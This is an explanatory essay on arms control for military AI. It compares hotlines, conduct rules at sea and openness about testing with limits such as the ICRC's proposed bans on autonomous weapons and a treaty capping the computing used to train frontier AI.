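# Arms control through communication and safety measures, without limits on weapons, and its use for military AI

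## Limits on weapons and measures of communication

Arms control is any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. The best-known examples are treaties that cap or ban weapons, especially those that limited the nuclear missiles of the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia). Rivals have also made agreements without limiting weapons. Washington and Moscow set up an emergency hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that meet at sea in 1972. Armed forces are now building artificial intelligence into weapons, warning systems and the staff work of command, and governments face a choice between the same two kinds of agreement. They can try to agree on which AI systems a military may have, or they can leave that open and agree to warn each other, behave predictably and guard against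 accidents.

### Cooperation without disarmament

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, two of the field's founders, gave the broad meaning of "arms control" its best-known form in their book *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In a passage that Michael Krepon reprints in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they describe the military relation between enemies as "not one of pure conflict and opposition". They say both sides want to avoid a war neither wants, to hold down the cost and risk of arming, and to limit a war if one starts.

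A smaller arsenal may or may not serve those ends. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, complained that American officials still talked about "levels" of armament, as though the only directions were up and down. He thought it an open question whether the United States should negotiate with its enemies for more arms, fewer arms, different arms or "arrangements superimposed on existing armaments". One of his examples was a land swap in which each superpower would let the other build observation posts on its soil. Both would have better warning of an attack without giving up any missiles. Schelling thought such bargains required a common interest rather than trust, and he suspected that the two sides would see that interest more clearly if they stopped pretending to trust each other.

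Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons, and it rests on a different theory of war from arms control. Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), in *Coming to Terms with Security*, a lexicon from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, trace it to the assumption that armaments are the main source of tension and war. On that assumption, fewer weapons are better almost by definition. An arms controller who follows Schelling asks whether each weapon makes a surprise attack more tempting, and may want more of some kinds. Larsen and Wirtz (2009), in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, accept that consequence and report that many disarmers of the early 1960s regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors to the cause. The broad meaning of arms control never quite reached the public. During the Cold War people came to expect a formal treaty, inspections and some means of enforcement,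 which is probably why they rarely think of a hotline as arms control.

### The security dilemma and inadvertent escalation

One reason for enemies to cooperate on their armed forces is the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe and arm in turn. Larsen and Wirtz explain that a government that sees a rival's new military programme cannot be sure of its purpose, so it assumes the worst and starts its own, which the rival then interprets in the same way. *The Purposes of Arms Control* adds that the problem is worse where technology favours the attacker, because a state that wants only to defend itself will still buy weapons that could strike its neighbours.

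The other part is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through accident, malfunction or misreading although neither side chose it. The political scientist Robert Jervis used "inadvertent" for wars that states could have avoided without sacrificing their core values. Schelling's essay explains how this could happen with nuclear weapons. If both sides believe it is better to strike first than second, a false alarm puts a government under pressure to fire before it has checked, and the other side, knowing this, has its own reason to hurry. Anything that reduces the advantage of striking first or makes false alarms rarer or quicker to clear up therefore helps.

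In practice, fear of another state's weapons and the danger of misreading its actions are connected. *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2020) gives the example of China, which was developing an early-warning system that could let it launch its nuclear missiles before an incoming attack destroyed them. The system responds to China's fear of American weapons, but it also creates the danger that China will mistake an American missile test for an attack. An agreed limit on the American weapons might ease the fear, and advance notice of tests would address the danger of misreading them.

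### Structural and operational arms control

*Toward a Conceptual Framework for Operational Arms Control in Europe's Central Region* (Davis, 1988), a RAND Corporation study of the front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, divides arms control into two kinds. Structural arms control limits the size and composition of forces, such as how many tanks or which missiles a side has. Operational arms control regulates what forces do and how ready they are. It covers training, exercises, troop positions and equipment storage, and Davis also included data exchanges and inspections.

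Operational measures can be strict. Davis wanted to limit both the number of units that either side could bring into action within a few weeks and the amount of ammunition and bridging equipment near the front. A general planning a surprise attack would have had to break those limits visibly before he could begin. Davis thought earlier work had underrated operational measures by associating them with modest steps against accidental war.

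"Operational" covers so much that narrower terms are useful. A capability limit, or structural arms control, restricts which weapons a state may develop or possess, how many, or with what features. A use limit governs when or how forces may use a weapon but does not restrict possession. Communication measures pass information between rivals, for example through a hotline, advance notice of an exercise, or a report after an incident. Conduct rules apply to forces that meet in peacetime and may require them to keep a distance or not to simulate an attack. Safety measures, such as locks, testing standards, and shared safety research, make the accidental or unauthorised use of a weapon less likely.

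Communication measures, conduct rules and safety measures usually go together under the name of confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define these by their method, which is to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits and reductions. (They keep "arms control" mostly for the limits, as many writers do.)

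Five agreements show the range.

| Agreement | Kind | What it restricts or requires | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, United States and Russia (signed 2010, expired February 2026) | Capability limit | At most 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers including those not deployed | Warheads in storage, shorter-range nuclear weapons, missile defences |
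| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Use limit | No use of lasers designed to blind people permanently, and no transfer of them | Research, production and possession; lasers for other military purposes |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, United States and Soviet Union (1972) | Conduct rule | No dangerous manoeuvres or mock attacks when ships and aircraft meet | The number, type and armament of ships and aircraft |
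| Hotline, United States and Soviet Union (1963) | Communication measure | Each capital keeps its end of the line working | All weapons and all operations |
| Agreement on nuclear accidents, United States and Soviet Union (1971) | Safety measure, with duties to notify | Each side maintains its own guards against accidental or unauthorised use and reports certain incidents and launches | The size and make-up of both arsenals |

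New START is the plainest case of a limit because its central terms were numbers. It counted launchers that were not deployed so that neither Russia nor the United States could "break out", which the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains as quickly expanding the deployed force beyond the treaty's limits. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 without an agreed replacement. Reuters reported that the size of the two strategic arsenals was no longer limited (Faulconbridge and Trevelyan, 2026, *New START nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*).

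### Where the line blurs

Limits on weapons and measures of communication are less separate in practice than in the table. Transparency, which means letting a rival see one's forces, plans or procedures, often serves verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. New START, for example, included communication measures within a treaty that limited weapons. SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* lists 18 on-site inspections a year, data exchanges twice a year and notices of launches. Russia stopped the inspections and notices during the war in Ukraine, but the limits on weapons formally remained until the treaty ended.

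States can also agree to transparency measures without limiting any weapons. The Open Skies Treaty, an example in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), let its members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory but capped no weapons. Acton and his co-authors proposed something similar for cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines, because they judged that the obstacles to limiting these missiles in the next treaty were insurmountable. Russia and the United States would tell each other twice a year, in confidence, how many they had deployed. Each could still build as many as it liked, but neither would be arming against an exaggerated guess about the other's missiles, which bears directly on the security dilemma. The declarations might look much like New START's data exchange, except that they would not be used to show compliance with a limit.

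Rules of conduct blur the line between limits on weapons and measures of communication, because they restrict what forces may do without limiting their weapons. The Incidents at Sea Agreement restricts how captains may steer and where they may point their guns, but it does not remove any ships from the fleet. The phrase "arms control without limits" is therefore accurate only if it means without limits on weapons. The ban on blinding lasers is also hard to classify, because it prohibits using the weapon for its only purpose but still allows states to stockpile it.

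Davis admitted a "realm of ambiguity" in his own scheme. Rules on the ratio of active to reserve forces, or on where troops live in peacetime, could go under either heading. He put location under operational arms control because forces can move fairly quickly. More importantly, he argued that the two kinds of arms control change each other's effects. NATO had fewer troops than the Warsaw Pact and made up for it with high readiness, so a badly designed limit on readiness could have hurt NATO more, even if it applied equally to both sides. If the numbers had been evened out first, the same limit might have made both sides safer. Davis concluded that negotiators should stop treating operational measures as a separate subject. His advice matters for anyone who hopes to take up communication and safety first and leave weapons for later, because a measure that looks neutral may favor one side when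 their forces are unequal.

### What military AI covers, and why counting fails

Military AI has several different uses. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Decision-support software sorts reports and proposes targets or plans, but leaves the order to an officer. Early-warning software searches radar and satellite data for signs of an attack. These uses can be closely linked. The American strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and Fujimoto and Benz consider AI central to "make sense". The strategy also aims to bring nuclear command and communications into the same network. The failures differ between uses. An autonomous weapon in a proxy war might misidentify its target and hit the forces of a great power, a risk that *Non-Great-Power Conflict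 and AI Risk* (2026) weighs against the chance that AI improves early warning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts more emphasis on time, since a rival may mistake an error for a deliberate act just when automation has left leaders fewer minutes to check. Militaries try to catch such faults through test and evaluation, in which they check that a system works as intended before and after they field it. A shared standard for test and evaluation would be the closest AI equivalent to the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear warheads.

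Limits on military AI are hard to verify, a problem that New START largely avoided. Inspectors can count launchers, but autonomous functions are intangible and "cannot be counted", as Nonproliferation E-Learning's *How to control?* puts it, so a limit would have to apply to what a system can do, which may not be visible from outside. The same drone could wait for an operator's order or choose its own targets, depending on software that its owner can replace. Nuclear inspectors had a version of this problem with two Soviet missiles that looked identical, and they solved it by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI, and suggest that the time for AI arms control in the narrow sense may not have come. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about AI development that needs thousands of specialised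 chips. He thinks that enough preparation could make verifying it as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. A finished program on a small computer inside a drone would be harder to verify. Verification matters because no authority stands above states to enforce a limit. States rely on reciprocity, as *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out, and a state can hardly reciprocate restraint it cannot see. Hotlines and rules about keeping a distance avoid the problem, since neither requires anyone to look inside the software. Safety measures avoid it only in part, because a rival's assurance that it has tested a system thoroughly may be about as hard to check as its promise not to have the system.

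## The case for communication and safety measures in military AI

Governments that cannot inspect each other's software can still agree on how their forces will communicate and behave. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has argued for such agreements in several works. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) took the Cold War's confidence-building measures as a model, though they doubted that these would succeed today without changes. Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, then listed possible measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. They offered the list for discussion and did not endorse every item.

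Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, has taken the idea to a wider group of states. She wrote a short framing paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, and a longer 2024 report with the same main title. In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) explains why such measures might work without inspectors.

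### An interest that enemies share

Rivals who agree on little else may both want to avoid an accidental war. According to CNAS, Washington and Moscow accepted after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 that they might one day fight, but neither wanted a war to start by accident. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks that even the United States and China share this interest. He points to the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans would keep control over nuclear weapons. That agreement is weak evidence of a shared interest in preventing accidents with drones and warships, where both militaries have more to gain from autonomy.

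Autonomous systems could start a fight that nobody wanted even if they worked as designed. CNAS gives the example of troops on a disputed border who are ordered to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Troops can follow this order because they know roughly what their government wants, and they can ignore an instruction that no longer makes sense. An autonomous vehicle follows its programming, and no commander can foresee every situation it will meet. Language models now handle loosely worded instructions fairly well, whereas CNAS wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance at all. A commander still cannot be sure, however, how a system will apply an order in circumstances that nobody tested.

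If an uncrewed vessel opens fire, the officers under attack do not know whether its government is sending a message or its software has done something no human intended. Human crews also exceed their orders, so this doubt is not new, but autonomy adds to it. The vessel's own leaders may also be unable to stop it, because militaries want some vehicles to carry on when they lose radio contact, and nobody can recall a vehicle that is out of contact. CNAS compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because they had not yet heard that their governments had made peace.

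Another danger arises before deployment. A military that expects its rival to field a new AI system soon may cut its own testing short, and the rival may do the same for the same reason. This is the security dilemma applied to how quickly each side fields its systems. CNAS calls the result a "race to the bottom" on safety, which it considers a better description of the problem than "arms race."

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney add that governments cannot be certain how a new weapon changes the unwritten rules of war until it has been used in combat, and that they might learn faster by talking to each other. Horowitz writes in his 2026 article that people often trust a new technology more than its performance deserves, and may trust it too little later, when it has improved. Talking might correct such mistakes. Excessive trust matters most in nuclear warning. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported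 an American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead. An officer who had learned to defer to an algorithm might not have done so. Horowitz expects psychology and the habits of military organisations to affect nuclear risk more than the technology itself does, which is why he sees a use for dialogue and shared norms.

### Why start with behaviour

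CNAS compares AI to computers and electricity, which no military could have been expected to do without. Puscas's framing paper calls a blanket ban on AI technologies unfeasible and unrealistic. Both are right about a blanket ban, but that does not settle whether states could ban one kind of weapon or one use. Horowitz and Scharre do not claim that it does, and although they do not cover limits, they say that states could pursue them alongside communication and safety measures.

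They also have a historical reason for caution. Around 1900 governments correctly foresaw that poison gas and aerial bombing would be dangerous, but they often wrote rules that did not fit the weapons that later developed. Voluntary measures are easier to revise. The proceedings of a 2023 workshop on AI models, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list this as an advantage but note that such measures are also easier to discard.

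States do not have to agree on what "AI" means before they agree on communication and safety measures. When Puscas brought diplomats together in May 2024, some worried that the lack of a definition would hold up any agreement. Others answered that states had agreed on confidence-building measures for outer space without ever defining a "space weapon".

Romansky divides these measures into those that deal with capabilities, such as exchanges of data about forces, and those that deal with behaviour, such as hotlines and regular talks. She emphasises behaviour because software is hard to inspect, and argues that exchanging information can help even if nobody verifies it. CNAS points out that rules of conduct can be checked, since another navy can see whether a drone kept its distance.

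The last step in the argument is that confidence-building measures require little of states. Romansky describes governments as unwilling to restrict themselves while rivals remain free, but according to Puscas's framing paper, these measures need not limit a state's development or adoption of AI. A state that has given up no weapons loses little if its rival cheats. However, measures that require so little may not change much, and the proposals differ a good deal in how much they would achieve.

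### Principles, talks and codes

The easiest proposal to carry out is for a government to publish principles for its own use of military AI. The US Defense Department adopted five in early 2020, which require its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Such principles may reassure other governments a little, but they may have more effect at home, where an official who wants a safer design can cite them when arguing with colleagues. They are vulnerable to hypocrisy. CNAS warns that a state that praises ethical AI and then uses AI for repression damages its own credibility, and may also damage the norm if other states don't object.

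Unofficial talks between academics and other experts, which diplomats call Track II, commit nobody to anything, so the experts can explore ideas that their governments would not yet discuss. Some of them may later enter government and take what they learned with them. But CNAS admits that the lack of commitment also limits the benefit of these talks.

Militaries could use direct talks to discuss particular machines. If one side sends an autonomous vehicle into waters that both patrol, the other side's officers could ask what it will do when a ship approaches, and the side that sent it could explain. Holding the talks in private helps, because neither side has to look tough for a domestic audience. But such talks are hardest to hold when the two sides trust each other least, which is also when they need them most.

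A code of conduct would set out in writing how states adopt and use military AI, probably without legal force. Horowitz and Scharre see several risks. Negotiating a vague code might use up the political will needed for anything more specific, while talks on a detailed one might fail because states can't agree on the details. Governments unhappy with the draft could leave and start a rival process, which is arguably what happened with codes for cyberspace. A state that held back from some AI weapon because it believed others were following the code would also be vulnerable if one of them cheated. Horowitz and Scharre think democracies face a greater risk of this, since their bureaucracies tend to make them comply with what they sign.

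Their answer is to keep the code informal, so that no country limits its capabilities in reliance on it. This protects the signatories from cheats, but the code would also leave every dangerous system in service, so any benefit would have to come from better understanding between the people who operate those systems.

### Openness about testing

Several proposals aim to prevent the race to the bottom in test and evaluation. Leaders could publicly insist on thorough testing and fund test institutions. They could also publish their testing methods without revealing what a particular system can do. The United States already takes a similar approach to legal reviews of new weapons, promoting the practice abroad but keeping individual reviews to itself. Militaries could then write common testing standards, or let civilian scientists from rival countries study AI safety together, much as American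 and Soviet crews cooperated in the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975.

The 2023 workshop suggested releasing even less. A defence ministry could publish its minimum standards of performance, or say only which capabilities make a system worrying enough to need approval and which officials must give it. A rival would then know that an official has to approve such systems, and roughly in which cases.

Testing suits this approach because militaries already want their weapons to work. CNAS sees little downside to the extra time proper testing takes in peacetime, though it expects armed forces to weigh the delay differently once a war has started. It acknowledges two larger drawbacks. Nobody could enforce or verify a common standard, so a state that publicly praised testing could still skimp on it. A rival that learned to test better might also end up with better weapons.

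### Rules for machines that meet

The most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It is modeled on the 1972 naval agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, but Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the old European rules for warships and privateers in wartime. Captains at sea were out of touch with their governments for long periods and had to act alone. Prize law told them which ships they could attack, how to mark their own ships, and how they had to treat a captured crew. An autonomous vessel is in a similar position, except that someone has to turn the rules into software before it leaves port.

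The agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they meet other forces. States could also tell each other about planned deployments in disputed areas. Officers would have a way to consult about incidents, possibly including a military hotline for use during them. CNAS does not think the agreement must be legally binding, but thinks it should be in writing so that everyone knows what to expect.

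Ideally, a state that broke the rules would harm itself. The ban on refusing to take prisoners works this way, because enemy soldiers who expect no mercy fight to the end. CNAS imagines a rule for autonomous vessels that might work similarly. Each state announces that its vessels will never shoot first but will return fire. If every state keeps to this, no vessel has a reason to fire first. A state could also announce the policy on its own. The rule depends on vessels identifying gunfire correctly, because a sensor that mistook a flare for a shot could start the exchange of fire that the rule is meant to prevent.

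Rules also fail when obeying them becomes too dangerous, as an example from CNAS itself shows. Prize law required a submarine to surface before it dealt with a merchant ship, which left the submarine vulnerable. In the First World War the advantage of attacking from below was too great, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. CNAS also concedes that incidents between China and the United States have continued despite their agreements on encounters at sea and in the air. It found some encouragement in a February 2020 call for confidence-building measures on military AI by Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's army, who cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

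Horowitz still supports the idea in 2026, but he describes it more modestly, as a forum for states to share information about deployments of systems that use machine learning. He suggests building it on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents. A forum should be easier to set up than a set of rules, but sharing information would not directly control how vessels behave at sea.

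Marking could support such rules. An autonomous vessel might carry special paint, lights or flags, or broadcast a radio signal, so that others know what kind of machine is approaching. But these marks would be easy to fake. A fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath sends a believable signal because the missiles are there, whereas a vessel could carry a mark for autonomy whether or not it was autonomous. The mark's meaning may also be hard to define, since one vessel can switch between several modes. Operators have had accidents because they misunderstood their own automated systems, and a foreign crew would know less about those systems. CNAS warns that a signal others trust but misread could be worse than no signal.

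States could also close some areas to autonomous systems, such as a demilitarised zone, an airliner route or waters that two countries claim. This would prevent dangerous encounters there. Incidents are most likely to escalate in disputed places, but a government that keeps its drones out of a disputed sea may seem to be weakening its claim. CNAS expects closed areas to work best where the parties already accept that a dispute exists and have arrangements to keep their forces apart.

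The CNAS list ends with two proposals for nuclear weapons. States would promise that humans will make every decision to launch, and would agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, bombers or fighters. The second is a capability limit, although it appears on a list of confidence-building measures. Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, but Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. They acknowledge a serious objection to the promise about launches. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want automatic retaliation, which the Soviet Union's Perimeter system reportedly came close to providing. Without automatic retaliation, that government might feel more pressure to strike early or to act on a false alarm. They worry less about cheating, because states would probably sign only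 if they already kept humans in control of launches. If so, the agreement would mainly stop them from automating launch decisions later.

### The 2023 workshop on foundation models

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held the workshop to examine foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. Chatbots use these models, and an army might use one to summarise intelligence. Participants included people from Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, universities and think tanks. Companies build most of these models, so they would have to carry out many of the measures. According to the proceedings, rivals could also share research on making models safer while keeping research on making them more powerful to themselves, because the two are partly separate.

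Hotlines would let governments establish who or what had caused an incident. The proceedings cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of another American ship nearby correctly judged that it was civilian, but he didn't say so because he trusted Aegis over his own judgment. AI may make it even harder to tell afterwards whether a person or a machine made the mistake. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the American defence secretary.

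The participants also wanted to share reports of accidents and near misses, as airlines do. They could not settle which behaviour counts as an incident, why anyone would report it, or how to ensure accurate reports without exposing trade secrets and private data. Experience with the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that these obstacles are real. Its members fill in forms each year about their relevant activities, and Puscas's 2024 report describes the submissions as scant and inconsistent. Some states lack trained staff, and more lack the will to report. Others make honest mistakes because they are short of time or their agencies do not coordinate, and these errors can look suspicious.

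A system card is a document that sets out what a model is for, where it fails, and what testers found when they tried to make it misbehave (called red teaming). A card for a military model could help outsiders interpret an accident. They would have trouble checking it, though, because system cards often describe the original model, while the public can use only a later version with safety training. Adversaries may also have reasons to overstate or understate what their models can do.

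Watermarks and records of origin are meant to counter forgeries, such as the March 2022 video in which a fake President Zelenskyy told Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. If governments marked what their own AI produces, others could trace it. But paraphrasing can remove a watermark from text, and compression can remove some watermarks from images. Some states may also not want their content to be traceable, because they want to be able to deny what they do.

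Joint exercises would let rivals search for dangerous behaviour in models or rehearse a crisis in a tabletop simulation. NATO's cyber defence centre already runs an exercise in responding to network attacks, which drew more than two thousand specialists from 32 countries in 2022. The workshop noted, however, that even a simulation can be difficult to arrange among states that distrust each other.

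Finally, laboratories could share the test questions they use to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, such as those about chemical weapons. Export laws restrict some of this material, and the method covers only known dangers. The participants were also unsure what would persuade states to join. Access to shared data might attract some countries, but probably not the United States or China, which already have plenty.

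### What diplomats thought they could accept

Puscas asked the states at her May 2024 workshop to rate each measure on a list from 1 (none) to 4 (high), once for how politically acceptable it was and once for how much good it would do. These are some of the averages.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
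| Hold unofficial exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how a state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
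| Set up a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The diplomats found steps that a state can take alone or that commit it to little the most acceptable. They expected agreed principles for dangerous uses to do the most good, but found them harder to accept. Talks between militaries rated well on both acceptability and expected benefit, which supports Horowitz and Scharre. New bodies may have scored low as much because of a shortage of staff as because of opposition, since small delegations already struggle to attend every meeting. Most of the scores differ by only a few tenths of a point, and Puscas warns that a larger group might have scored the list differently.

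### An invented encounter at sea

Suppose that two rival states patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed vessels, and two of the vessels approach each other head-on from three nautical miles apart, each at 30 knots. The gap closes at 60 knots, or one nautical mile a minute, so they would meet in three minutes. If an agreed rule requires them to stay at least one nautical mile apart, they have two minutes to turn away.

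Most of the useful work has to happen before the vessels meet. Closing the strait to autonomous vessels would prevent the encounter. If the strait is open, each navy could announce that it is sending a vessel, and officers could discuss in advance what it will do when another approaches. Engineers have to put the agreed rules into the software while the vessel is in port. They also have to test whether it can recognise a fast boat coming straight at it, at night and in heavy rain. Openness about testing matters because each navy relies on the other's engineers as well as its own.

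Once the three minutes begin, only what is already on board is reliable. A mark or radio signal can identify each vessel as autonomous. The conduct rules can make both turn to starboard, as ships meeting head-on normally do, and hold their fire unless fired on. An operator with a live link may be able to take over his own vessel, but not the other one. The military hotline in the CNAS proposal would hardly help at this speed, because a watch officer would have to notice the danger, call his counterpart and explain it, and the counterpart would then have to contact his own vessel. At 5 knots each, the same approach would take 18 minutes, and the call might be worth making.

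Leaders could not use a hotline to intervene during the encounter. Even if the two presidents were already on the line, reports would have to travel up two chains of command, the presidents would have to agree on what to do, and orders would have to travel back down, all within three minutes. A vessel out of radio contact would still not receive its order.

If the vessels collide or one of them fires, the military hotline becomes useful, because officers can say whether anyone intended the incident and warn that other vessels nearby are running the same software. The leaders' line matters in the first hours, when each government is deciding whether to retaliate. By then both presidents know that something has happened, and each can ask whether the other ordered it. Over the following weeks, the two navies can compare records, report the fault and change the rule or the program.

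## The case for limits on military AI

Neither navy in that strait wanted a fight, and most communication and safety measures assume that rivals want to avoid one. People who want to forbid some weapons worry at least as much about wars in which those weapons work as intended. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour a user cannot understand, predict and explain, and all those that target people. The rest would remain legal, with limits on what they attack, how long and over how wide an area they operate, and whether civilians may be nearby. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous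 weapons that target people or are outside meaningful human control, and to restrict the others, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Neither proposal would ban military AI as such. The ICRC's definition includes some weapons that contain no AI, such as landmines, and excludes software that only advises an officer. Governments have not accepted the proposals. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

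### Weapons that work as intended

An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile, which might be the shape, speed or heat of a type of vehicle. The person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The law of war still requires that person to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. The ICRC concludes that commanders have to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and time in which it is active.

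A commander can probably do this for a gun that defends a warship against missiles. It is much harder when the targets are people. The law protects a soldier once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, but his shape and body heat have not changed. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

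Some objects can also gain and lose their status as lawful targets. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be back on its ordinary route by the time the weapon detects it. A tank remains a military object. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous attacks only on objects such as tanks, radars, missiles and warships. Armed forces mostly limit their use of these weapons in this way now, but the ICRC fears that they are starting to relax that limit.

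A hotline would not prevent any of these deaths, because neither government has misunderstood the other. Talks between rival militaries would also not reach everyone who might use such weapons. The ICRC warns that weapons built to attack people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

Supporters of communication and safety measures can answer that the law already forbids the worst of this, and that thorough testing and legal review would stop many bad weapons before they were used. The ICRC partly agrees. It thinks a rigorous review of each new weapon should already produce many of the limits it wants, but it notes that states disagree about what existing law requires. A specific rule would settle that disagreement and, the ICRC (2026) adds in another paper, spare developers costly redesigns. Testing is a good way to deal with malfunctions, but it does little about a weapon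 that reliably kills whoever fits a target profile if the government that owns it is content with that profile, though such a government may not sign a treaty either.

### Racing with better information

If talks show a government that its rival is building something useful, they also give it a reason to build the same thing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric said in August 2026 that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

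A mutual limit changes the incentive, since each state gives up the weapon on condition that the others do. A main reason for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was to avoid a costly race in warships, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). Such a bargain can be hard to complete. An overwhelming majority of states banned anti-personnel mines, but the ICRC says some military powers will not give them up before their potential adversaries do.

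Communication can still slow an arms race driven by an exaggerated guess about a rival, as the proposed declarations of cruise missiles were meant to do, but it gives a government no reason to relax if its guess was right. Supporters of communication measures have a better answer, which is that the technology changes quickly. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that private companies lead AI development and that AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. By the time negotiators finish a treaty, the systems it covers might no longer be in use.

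In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre recommend that states start with dialogue and relatively uncontroversial agreements to get used to cooperating on military AI. Scharre also helped write the CNAS list of communication measures.

### A cap on frontier AI

Some proposals would limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, instead of particular weapons, and would affect both civilian and military uses. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) describes a race among companies that resembles the one among states. Each company wants, or claims to want, to slow down and spend more on safety, but none can do so without being overtaken. Finke assumes that China and NATO members have agreed to limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and asks how the limit should end.

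States expect large benefits from AI, so they are unlikely to accept a cap without some way out. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. Their exit terms dealt mainly with states that wanted to leave early.

Everyone could verify a fixed end date for the cap, but companies could spend the last year preparing for a burst of development the day after. If the cap instead rose after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it in place could cause an accident. Finke settles on a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions, they would either extend the term by two years or end the agreement.

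A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, a signatory could leave in time to stay ahead.

As Finke acknowledges, the cap would slow development but not stop it, because developers would go on improving their data and methods. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given standard in one test of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If all training became more efficient at that rate, computing needs would halve between six and seven times in five years, and a model that initially needed a hundred times the permitted computing would then fit under the cap.

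The cap would not affect existing models either. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, and an army could put a permitted model into a weapon.

Finke assumes that signatories cannot physically halt each other's training, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Advocates of communication could fairly object that reputation is a weak safeguard against a rival's military advantage, and that sharing safety research demands much less. But sharing research does not relieve anyone's fear of falling behind, which is the reason for the cap.

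### Weapons too fast to supervise

An autonomous weapon may choose and attack targets so quickly that its user cannot step in. The ICRC argues that the law of war may then oblige the user to pick a weapon that would let a human stop the strike, if one is available. It also wants designers to make sure that users can watch an autonomous weapon and switch it off. If that is impossible, the weapon should destroy or disable itself once it no longer serves its purpose. States accepted a simple version of this idea in 1907, when they agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless after their users lost control of them.

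Limits on military AI apply when weapons are built, long before a crisis in which leaders might have only minutes to act. Experiments on speed and escalation provide evidence about how great that danger is. If it is serious, measures that require the two sides to talk will often come too late.

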